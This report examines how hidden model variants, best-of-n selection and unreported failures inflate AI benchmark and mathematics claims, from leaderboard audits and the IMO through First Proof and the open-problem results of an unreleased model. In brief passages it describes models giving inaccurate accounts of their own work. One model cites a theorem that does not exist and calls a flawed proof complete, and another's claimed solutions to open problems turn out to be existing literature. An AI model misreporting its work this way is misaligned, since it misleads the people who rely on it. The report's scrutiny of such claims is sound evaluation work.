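G is the luck shared by all the variants' leads, including any bad luck of the rival. It follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ρ. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ(...) is the chance that one variant's lead stays below z for a given value of G. Raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k leads stay below z, and subtracting that from one gives the chance that at least one doesn't. The lead remains statistically significant if P is no more than 5%.

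Suppose a company reports 62% on a 100-question test on which its rival scored 50%. With that correlation, the standard error of the lead is about 5 points, so z is 2.4, and the lead is clearly significant if there were no hidden variants. It would stay significant for up to six tries if the company's variants varied independently, up to nine if they had a correlation of 0.56, and more than 100 if they had a correlation of 0.9. For a reader who thinks the company tried about 20 versions, whether the lead is significant therefore depends on how alike they were.

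This bias is hard to judge even with full data. Yang and Chen fine-tuned a family of small models from the same base in different ways and measured how closely their results agreed. The correlation was 0.90 across all the individual questions, but only 0.46 between the models' average scores on two benchmarks. A leaderboard average gives both benchmarks equal weight even if one is ten times as long, so most of the luck in the average comes from the shorter one. Here that was a mathematics test with 1,319 questions, which produced 91% of the variance and on which the models agreed much less.

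For the best of 27 variants, the excess is about 0.6 standard errors if the correlation is 0.90 and about 1.5 if it is 0.46. The result also depends on what is treated as a random draw. The correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects of the longer test, rather than single questions, as the random draws.

### An audit of 394 leads

Yang and Chen applied their method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, an older public ranking of downloadable models. They used the results of 395 models on 28,659 questions from six benchmarks to test each claim that a model was better than the one ranked just below it.

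Of the 394 claims that a model beat the one ranked just below it, 391 lacked statistical support, even before any correction for hidden variants. The typical lead was 0.17 standard errors, roughly a tenth of what significance requires. Neighbours in a ranking of 395 models will almost inevitably have similar scores, and the first model may still be clearly better than the fiftieth. But a claim that a new model has just overtaken its nearest rival is the kind that usually lacked support.

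Hidden selection could matter only for the other three. The third-ranked model's lead, at 1.81 standard errors, is no longer supported if the company tried even three variants. The second-ranked model's lead still holds after the standard correction for 27 tries, which makes no assumption about correlation. However, the statistical model behind the curve doesn't apply, because the two competitors' results were too similar.

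The top-ranked model led by 2.61 standard errors. If it was chosen from 27 hidden variants, that lead is enough to support the top ranking only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. In the public model families that Yang and Chen measured on this kind of average, the least similar pairs had correlations between 0.42 and 0.79, so 27 variants would make the top claim doubtful. There is no evidence that there were 27, a number Yang and Chen took from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena. On a newer version of the leaderboard, they found a lead of 3.01 standard errors, which held up after every correction they made for 27 tries.

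The method's guarantee holds only if the company fixed its set of variants before testing them. Much development probably breaks this condition, because developers look at the benchmark results and then train new variants to do better. The method also covers only the choice of variant, not the choice of benchmarks or settings. A lead that passes the test shows that at least one of the company's variants beats the rival, though perhaps not the one previewed, and a lead may be real even if it fails.

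It also needs each model's result on every question, which companies seldom publish with a preview. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers how many candidates they tested and for a record of how they chose them. Singh and colleagues go further, proposing that the Arena limit private variants, for example to three at a time, and permanently publish every score.

### Does the bias show up across the industry?

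If developers optimise heavily for the benchmarks they advertise, or publish only flattering results, models should look stronger on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this as a side analysis in their Epoch AI paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind, one of the developers in question, funded the work and employed two of the five authors.

The paper's main purpose is to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then finds the values that best fit the formula

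score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and o3 has 2.51. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year.

To test for gaming, Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. They compared 9 optimized-for benchmarks with 10 others, using only benchmarks from 2024 onwards so that both groups would be about equally hard. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group. The estimates from the optimized-for benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average.

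They then repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups to see how large a gap would arise by chance. A gap as large as the one they had observed was not unusual. The p-values averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark they used to anchor the scale. They found no statistically significant evidence of optimising for benchmarks or of strategic reporting.

The test makes a very large bias across the whole industry unlikely, but a gap of 0.12 still equals two to three months of progress at the paper's rates, and is nearly as large as the difference between o3 and GPT-5. The ten most capable models were all within about 0.2 of each other, so a bias of this size could easily change which company seems to be ahead, though it would hardly change an estimate of how fast AI is improving.

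The test also could not have reliably detected a bias that small. If the random splits produced a roughly normal spread of differences, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that a gap had to reach about 0.2 to 0.25, or four to six months of progress, to be significant.

The way the benchmarks were grouped further weakens the test. If one developer published a score on a benchmark, it counts as advertised for every developer, and developers may have worked on benchmarks in the other group without publishing a score. Averaging over all the models would also hide one company that behaved much worse than the rest.

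Some kinds of selection would not show up in this data. Part of the data comes from Epoch AI's own runs, and rerunning a model removes the luck that led a developer to pick a particular score or variant. Where the data contained several results for a model under different settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest, so they couldn't tell whether a company had also picked its highest result. They also left out systems built for one benchmark, such as special scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified. Chatbot Arena wasn't among the benchmarks, so the rating of the unreleased Maverick could not have affected the result.

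## What did the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad results reveal about hidden models?

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models had almost certainly not trained on the answers, and both companies published their models' proofs for anyone to check. But neither company described its method in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

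### The contest and its scoring

The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, with up to six from each country. On each of two consecutive days, contestants have four and a half hours to work on three problems using only pen and paper. Each problem requires a complete proof and is worth seven points, with some points available for partial progress. About half of the contestants win a medal, and about one in twelve wins gold.

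In 2025, a gold medal required 35 points, equal to five perfect solutions. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that 67 of the 630 contestants reached it. Of those, 46 scored exactly 35, as did both AI models, so losing one point would have dropped any of them to silver. Five students got full marks.

### Two claims of 35 points

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that an experimental reasoning model had taken the exam under the same rules as the students. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on the score. OpenAI chose the markers, so the result was self-reported. The model solved the first five problems and submitted nothing for the sixth.

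Google's model also solved the first five problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria they use for students' work. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and said the graders found the proofs clear and precise.

According to a note at the end of Google's announcement, the IMO confirmed that the submitted solutions were complete and correct, but did not validate Google's system, processes or underlying model. Outsiders therefore can't learn from the grading how many proofs the model wrote before Google submitted one, or how much computation it used.

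One coordinator doubted that the grading deserved to be called official. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Normally, coordinators follow a confidential marking scheme, hear from team leaders and consult one another to keep marks consistent. There were also no formal rules for AI entries. Companies did not have to reveal a failure, whereas the IMO publishes every student's mark, even a zero.

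The hurried marking probably didn't affect the scores much. Consistency between markers matters most for partial credit, and both companies claimed five complete solutions and no credit for the sixth problem. A reader who replied to the coordinator's post had looked at both companies' proofs of Problems 1, 4 and 5 and thought they would all most likely earn full marks.

The companies also described their training differently. Google had given its model extra training on theorem-proving and problem-solving data. OpenAI said that its model was not built for the IMO and relied on new general-purpose techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify. If so, its result is better evidence than Google's of what the same techniques might do in other fields, though outsiders had no way to test the model on other tasks. OpenAI's Noam Brown also said that the company had spent months collecting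 good mathematical data and training on it, so the use of general-purpose techniques did not rule out special preparation in mathematics.

OpenAI had apparently not yet trained its model to write for readers, which is a small clue about how close the model was to being a product. Its published proofs are clipped and informal, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis compared them to a talk by an inexperienced speaker who keeps muttering reassurances.

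### The dispute over timing

OpenAI published its result after the closing ceremony but before the closing party, and Google waited until the following Monday, 21 July. In a statement quoted by Willison, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said the IMO's board had asked all AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved.

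Brown gave a different account. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody had offered it an ordinary-language contest. Before publishing, OpenAI spoke to one board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and it did.

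Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI's decision, wrote that the companies working with the IMO had agreed on 16 July to hold their announcements until 28 July or later. If so, the IMO must have relaxed the date, because it allowed Google to publish a week before then. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, an essay that collects these statements, concludes that OpenAI broke no agreement but did not properly honour the contest or give others an adequate chance to verify its result.

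Both hidden models worked on the same new problems in the same month and got the same score, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The order of the announcements doesn't show which company was ahead, but for two days outsiders had only OpenAI's result and could easily have concluded that it had a lead. Harmonic, a smaller company whose model writes computer-checked proofs, also solved the same five problems.

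### Can the format change the result?

On the weekend of OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao warned against treating AI's ability as a single quantity. He argued that what an AI system can do varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help it gets and on how people report its results. He asked readers to imagine an IMO team whose leader changes the rules. The students would still write every solution, but a team that might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of the changed ones.

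The table compares Tao's changes with what the two companies disclosed.

| Tao's change to the contest | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Allow days per problem, or speed up time for the students | 4.5-hour sessions, computation undisclosed | 4.5-hour limit, computation undisclosed |
| Rewrite the problems in an easier form | No | No |
| Allow tools, textbooks or the internet | No tools or internet | A collection of good solutions to mathematics problems |
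| Let all six students work on a problem together | Undisclosed | The model explored several solutions in parallel and combined them |
| Suggest promising approaches | None mentioned | General tips on IMO problems |
| Submit only the best of several solutions | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Withdraw quietly if the team does badly | Possible | Possible |

Google's 2024 and 2025 entries worked under different conditions. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points, a silver-medal result, but experts first translated the problems into formal languages and the computation took two to three days. In 2025, Google's model read the official problems and finished within the students' time limit, though that limit did not restrict how much computation it used.

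Tao said he would not comment on any self-reported contest result unless the company had disclosed its method beforehand, and that this was not aimed at any one company. OpenAI said it followed the students' rules, which addresses his concerns about tools and wording but doesn't establish how many attempts the model made or how OpenAI chose among them. Google disclosed more about the help its model received, but published neither the prompt nor the amount of computation.

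*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but argues that they matter mainly for comparing models. Almost any ordinary student would still score zero, even with nearly all the advantages Tao describes. The essay also argues that running many copies of a model at once is fair, since a company can use them that way on real problems.

This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the models were very good at mathematics, but it doesn't show how much better the hidden models were than the public ones. Public models were far closer to gold than an ordinary student is, and the format greatly affected their results.

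### How did public models do on the same problems?

For *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested public models on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Their project, run from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, gives models new competition problems within hours or days of the contest, before developers have had time to train on them.

To produce one answer, a model wrote 32 proofs for the same problem, then judged them in pairs in a knockout tournament until one was left. Two human markers graded the winner without knowing which model had written it. Each model went through this four times per problem, and the table shows its average marks. The last row shows the score that both OpenAI and Google reported for their hidden models. No model earned any points on Problem 6, so the table leaves it out.

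| Model | Total (of 42) | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| o3 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Hidden models | 35 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

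Bronze required 19 points, so none of the public models would have won a medal. GPT-5 came out only in August, so Gemini 2.5 Pro was the highest-scoring model already public during the contest. It trailed the hidden models by 21.7 points, 13 of them on Problems 1 and 2.

Even these scores depended on extra computation. One marker looked through some of the proofs the models had written before the tournament and found many very weak. The marker estimated that without the tournament the models would probably have scored below 10%, or about four points. This estimate is one person's impression of a sample, but it suggests that the tournament at least tripled Gemini's score.

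### Five problems with a public model

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems as the hidden models when run in a better scaffold, a program that repeatedly checked and revised its proofs. Huang and Yang did no training and turned off web search, code and all other tools.

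The program is designed to get around a limit on how long the model can reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, which Huang and Yang consider too few for a typical IMO problem. The model almost always used them all on its first try. The program therefore prompts it for a proof, then prompts it again to review and improve that proof, which gives the model another 32,768 tokens.

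Next, the program prompts the same model to act as a strict marker. The model checks the proof step by step and lists the problems, separating critical errors from steps that only need more justification. It can then remove false complaints from the list before it revises the proof and checks it again. The program accepts a proof only if it passes this check five times, and rejects one that keeps failing. Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure as needed for each problem.

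With this scaffold, Grok 4 and GPT-5 also solved the first five problems, and all three models failed on the sixth. Huang and Yang reported a result of 85.7%, but five problems out of six is 83.3%, or 35 points.

There are several reasons to treat this as weaker than the companies' results. In the first version of the experiment, Huang and Yang told Gemini to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2, the two problems where it had trailed the hidden models the most. They later got solutions to both without hints, but used more computation. They also checked the proofs themselves, and they say only that they ran the procedure "some number of times", so readers can't tell how often it failed. Nothing in their account suggests they kept to the students' time limit. GPT-5's result has a further weakness because the model came out after the contest, so its training data could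 have included the problems.

An independent test on another contest makes the scaffold's effect more credible. The MathArena team ran Huang and Yang's published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the scaffold and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it third and 92nd, respectively, among 434 human participants. The contest took place after Huang and Yang had released their code, so they couldn't have adjusted it to those problems.

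Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the same exam therefore range from perhaps four points to 35 depending on the set-up, which illustrates Tao's argument. The hidden models may well have been much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's in particular may have needed less help. But a score of 35 doesn't prove that, because a company could have reached it with a model that was already public.

### How hard were the problems?

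Another reason for caution is that the 2025 contest happened to be a poor test of new abilities. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes this case using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. On Chen's scale, an easy IMO problem rates about 5 and a "brutal" one rates 50. He rated the first five problems of 2025 at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth at 50.

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 contest had five problems rated 25 or lower for difficulty, one rated 50, and none in between. Since 2000, only one other contest had included five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems had received a 50. The 2025 results could therefore show only that the hidden models' ability lay somewhere between those two ratings.

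AI systems had already solved problems with difficulty ratings above 25. In May 2025, Google reported that an earlier version of Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Traders on prediction markets had thought an AI gold medal in 2025 was unlikely, but part of the surprise may be due to a lucky set of problems.

Epoch AI also examined the proofs and found no sign of a new kind of reasoning. In Problem 1, n lines cover a triangular grid of points, and the solver must find how many of them can be parallel to none of the triangle's sides. A person can see that when n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so it is enough to study the case n = 3. Both companies' models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra, perhaps because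 language models have little spatial intuition. On Problem 3, the hardest one they solved, the models took the same straightforward route as human solvers.

The models' reliability did impress Epoch AI. Each model submitted one proof for each of the five problems, and none of the proofs had a logical gap. To have a 50% chance of solving all five, a model must solve each one about 87% of the time (0.87^5 ≈ 0.5). Gemini 2.5 Pro earned at most 71% of the marks on any of these problems, even after choosing from 32 proofs.

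Reliability on ordinary-language proofs is valuable because no simple program can check them. Wei said OpenAI's model "knew" that it lacked a correct solution to Problem 6, which would be useful in any field where a confident wrong answer can do serious harm. Epoch AI found this plausible, since language models are fairly good at judging such proofs. The same skill would help a system choose the best of many attempts, so a reliable submission doesn't mean the model was reliable on each attempt.

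### When could the public use a gold-level model?

Luong and Lockhart said that Google would give a version of its model to trusted testers, including mathematicians, and then to AI Ultra subscribers. Subscribers got Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, 11 days after the announcement. This version was a faster variant of the model that had won gold, and it reached bronze level on the same problems in Google's own tests.

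The released version also failed all six times Epoch AI's writer tried it on an older IMO problem, rated 35 for difficulty, that no public model could solve. The writer couldn't try the gold-medal version, so this doesn't show how much ability the model lost before release. The bronze result is better evidence that Google gave up some performance for speed.

Wei did not expect OpenAI to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for "several months", and Altman, its chief executive, said "many months". GPT-5 came out on 7 August, less than three weeks after the announcement. As OpenAI had warned, it did not match the preview, and its 16 points in MathArena's test were below bronze.

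GPT-5 solved the five problems in Huang and Yang's scaffold, though there is doubt about its training data. The clearest case of a released OpenAI model reaching gold level without such a scaffold is GPT-5.6 Sol, which got full marks on the 2026 problems in an outside test, so the wait was at most about a year. An earlier release, such as GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, may already have reached gold level.

Results from programming contests in 2025 suggested a smaller gap between hidden and public models. In August, OpenAI reported that a group of its models had outscored all but five human contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics. In September, it reported solving all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11, and an advanced version of Google's Deep Think solved 10. GPT-5, which was already public, produced 11 of OpenAI's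 12 solutions. An experimental model solved the last and hardest problem and chose which solutions to submit.

### The 2026 olympiad

Two Chinese companies reported full marks on the next IMO, held in Shanghai in July 2026. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* identifies them as Huawei, with a system called Celia, and Xiaohongshu, a social media company known in English as RedNote. Only seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. The gold threshold fell from 35 in 2025 to 29, so the students probably found the problems harder.

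The conditions addressed some of Tao's objections. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. RedNote said that the rules banned human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. The companies did not disclose how much computation they used or how many attempts they made.

RedNote's model, dots-note-3.0, was still in beta. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes it as the lightest of a family of three. The company promised to release it openly "in the near future" but gave no date. Public models were doing about as well on the same problems, so a perfect score from RedNote's smallest model does not necessarily indicate a large hidden lead. It could show only that the company had caught up with public models in this kind of mathematics.

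Anthropic ran the best-documented test of a public model and reported it in the Claude Opus 5 system card, published on 24 July 2026. The model wrote four proofs of each problem with no tools or scaffold and a limit of 256,000 tokens per answer. A proof passed only if three AI judges, two of them Anthropic models, all rated it correct, and all 24 passed. Human experts then marked the first proof of each problem and gave all six full marks, for a total of 42.

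Anthropic chose in advance which proofs the experts would mark, so it couldn't have picked the best ones. It did rerun one of the 24 answers, with lower reasoning effort, after the model ran out of tokens. The results also leave some uncertainty about how often Opus 5 would repeat them. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 24 successes in a row would be compatible with a success rate as low as 88%. At that rate, the model would get a perfect score slightly less than half the time.

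Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* compares eight public models, but under looser conditions. Cline, which makes a coding tool, ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem. Two AI models marked the proofs without being told which model wrote each one, and a third settled disagreements. The prices cover only the best run for each model.

| Model | Score out of 42 | Price |
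|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | $0.23 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash's 12-cent gold is doubtful. The model finished one point above the threshold after Cline had picked its best attempts, and it completely solved only three of the six problems. If it had been given one attempt at each problem, as students are, it might well have missed gold. The top scores are more convincing because other testers also got 42 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

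Informal tests of the same model can still differ by a full problem's worth of points. The investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to four leading models, including Kimi K3, and reported that each scored 42 points. In Cline's test, Kimi K3 scored 35 even with its best attempts.

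## What do solved research problems show about an unreleased model?

During 2026, AI companies increasingly demonstrated unreleased models by publishing proofs of new mathematical results. By then, public models were scoring close to full marks on the olympiad and FrontierMath's hardest tier, so another high score would have revealed little. Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model, which makes it much better evidence in that respect than a self-reported score. But they can't tell from the proof how many other problems the company tried, how much it spent, or how much its mathematicians helped.

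### From test scores to proofs

Some of these problems are open, meaning nobody is known to have solved them, and others are unpublished, meaning a mathematician has solved them but kept the solution off the internet. Either way, a model should have no answer to memorise. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also says that benchmarks can miss some of the hardest parts of research, such as sustaining a long chain of reasoning and writing an argument that survives expert scrutiny.

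A benchmark score is an average over a fixed list of questions, so it gives some idea of how the model would do on another such question. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls a solved open problem an "existence proof", meaning that it shows AI can solve such a problem at least once.

If a computer has checked a proof in Lean, nobody has to trust the model or the company that the proof is valid. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. Someone also has to check that the problem was still open. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing solutions in the literature.

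Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a 2026 lecture by Terence Tao, list what announcements of this kind usually leave out. Companies announce successes but not failures, and Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Companies seldom disclose the number of attempts, the amount of computation or the guidance that mathematicians gave, and it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Companies also do not systematically give the same problems to several models.

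### First Proof, February 2026

A group of 11 mathematicians tried to get better evidence through a project called First Proof. According to *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* (Howlett, 2026), they were frustrated that companies claimed mathematical results without being open about how they got them. On 5 February 2026 they published ten lemmas, small theorems used to prove larger ones, from their own unpublished work. Each had a human proof of at most five pages. Anyone had a week to try to prove them.

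The group had already tried the problems on the best public models, which proved the ninth and tenth. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. During the week, amateurs and professional mathematicians built scaffolds around public models, but these solved only one more problem.

OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training and published attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI withdrew its claim to the second problem after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It still thought at least five proofs were probably right: the fourth, fifth, sixth, ninth and tenth.

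Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, seemed to solve six problems, though experts disagreed about one. Together, the two companies' systems fully or partly solved as many as eight, compared with three for the public efforts. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) calls this "an unexplained gap" and suggests three possible causes: better unreleased models, better internal scaffolds, and undisclosed help from mathematicians.

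Comparing eight with three exaggerates any one company's lead, because the eight combines problems solved by OpenAI and Google. If OpenAI solved five and Google six, and they covered eight between them, both solved only three of the same problems. OpenAI led the public models in the organisers' tests by five to two, solving both of the problems they solved and three more. If the systems were equally good, and each of those three problems was equally likely to favour either side, all three would favour OpenAI one time in eight, so ten problems are too few to establish that the unreleased model was better.

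### How did people help?

First Proof's rules banned mathematical input from humans, but the organisers didn't enforce them. OpenAI said that it ran its model with "limited human supervision" and described what its staff did:

- They sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt.
- After experts commented on some of the proofs, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them.
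- They passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

Some of this help goes beyond supervision. A mathematician who recognises a promising strategy has done part of the work, and asking the model to clarify a weak step shows it where to look for a mistake. Choosing among attempts is best-of-n with a human expert as the judge, which few users could match. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation. It later published prompts that "aim to simulate" what its staff had typed, so outsiders can see what kind of help the staff gave but not how much.

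OpenAI's James R. Lee said that the model could already solve the ninth and tenth problems when he first tried it, and that it solved at least three more as its training continued. Those two were the ones public models had solved, so OpenAI's model had no visible lead on this test at the start of the week. Lee attributed the later successes to training, which may be right, but the later attempts could also have benefited from what the staff had learned from the earlier ones.

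Google's team said that Aletheia had worked with "absolutely no human intervention". The organisers could not confirm this, and they designed the next round so that they wouldn't have to rely on a company's own account.

### A stricter second batch

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves. Under the rules in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), each entry had to rely on models that were publicly available by 28 May. It received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer, with no further contact. Entrants also had to let First Proof publish their code, outputs and logs.

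Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that First Proof's organisers turned down offers to test internal models because they wanted to inform people about tools that mathematicians could use. Only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the protocol. Howlett (2026) notes in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that Anthropic gave money to the project but did not enter a model.

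Thirty expert referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. At least two read each proof, and the editors then placed it in one of four categories: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. Proofs in the top two categories passed. Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level problems that were absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

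| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. ProofCouncil passed six and would probably have passed a seventh, but errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from answering a problem that the plain model solved. The UCLA scaffold passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone but cost 41 times as much.

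The referees' reports show how misleading a proof in ordinary language can be. For a problem by the geometer Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to one of Guth's own papers, which contains no such theorem. The model described another of its proofs as complete but misquoted a known result at the key step. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error.

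Unpublished problems can also be closer to the literature than they appear. Three systems solved a problem from Richard Schwartz by adapting the proof of a related theorem he had published in 2025. Two of them even reused the labels in his diagrams without citing his paper. Adapting the proof took some skill, but it is weaker evidence of originality than ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about random heat equations. That solution used a different approach from the human one and impressed the referees.

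### Did the gap remain?

No internal system took part in the second batch, so it couldn't measure the gap between internal and public systems directly, but its results can be roughly compared with the first batch's. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five problems without human help, as many as OpenAI's internal model had probably solved in February. The new problems were probably no easier, since their human proofs could run to eight pages instead of five and several other public models had failed all ten in short preliminary tests. Public models therefore took about four months to roughly match the internal model's result.

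The unreleased models had improved in the meantime. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. Erdős's 1946 conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The problem was much harder than a First Proof lemma, which suggests that OpenAI still had a better model than its public ones, though one success doesn't show how much better.

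### Ten results from an unreleased Astra

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published what it called "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the problems had been open for at least ten years, with no progress on the main result in that time. One result established that non-sofic groups exist, settling a central open question in the theory of infinite groups. Another gave new limits on how densely spheres can fill a space with many dimensions.

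Astra found the arguments, and people then worked with it to turn them into papers. Astra also wrote a Lean proof of each result. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript is 249 pages long and that the Lean files contain no unproved steps. This was a large improvement on February, when OpenAI needed outside experts to find out that one of its proofs was wrong.

OpenAI also released an account of how the model reached each solution. Willison (2026) notes that a language model wrote these accounts afterwards from reasoning that OpenAI kept private. They may help a mathematician understand a proof, but they are poor evidence of how many failed attempts came before it.

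Reports differ on the cost. Willison understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each result, while The Decoder took $2,000 as the total for all ten. OpenAI's page supports The Decoder's reading, since it puts the cost of all the tokens used to find the ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 per result.

The estimate uses the price of GPT-5.6 Sol because Astra was not yet on sale. It covers only finding the solutions, not writing the papers, producing the Lean proofs or working on problems that Astra failed to solve.

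### How many problems did Astra fail to solve?

OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success and hadn't spent much on each. OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) repeats a rumour from a mathematician's blog that OpenAI attempted about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%. This is hearsay, but it illustrates how much the number of attempts matters.

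If OpenAI tried N problems and spent c dollars on each failure, then

cost per success = (2,000 + c × (N − 10)) / 10

A failed attempt may well cost more than a successful one, because a model can stop when it finds a proof but otherwise continues until it gives up or reaches a limit. The table therefore shows two possible values of c.

| Problems tried | Success rate | Cost per success if a failure costs $200 | Cost per success if a failure costs $1,000 |
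|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $200 | $200 |
| 20 | 50% | $400 | $1,200 |
| 50 | 20% | $1,000 | $4,200 |
| 100 | 10% | $2,000 | $9,200 |
| 500 | 2% | $10,000 | $49,200 |

Even the highest figure in the table may be a good price for solving a famous problem. The proofs would also be just as valid if there were 490 failures, whereas a benchmark score that a company picked from many variants is probably too high. So the missing count of failures does little to weaken OpenAI's claim that its unreleased model could produce important mathematics.

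The number of problems the model tried matters much more to a mathematician who wants to know whether it will solve one particular problem. A model that solves 50% of the problems it tries is worth trying first, but one that solves 2% will probably fail. The number also matters for comparing models, because a weaker model that tries 500 problems could produce as many solutions as a stronger one that tries 20.

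### Could public models have solved them?

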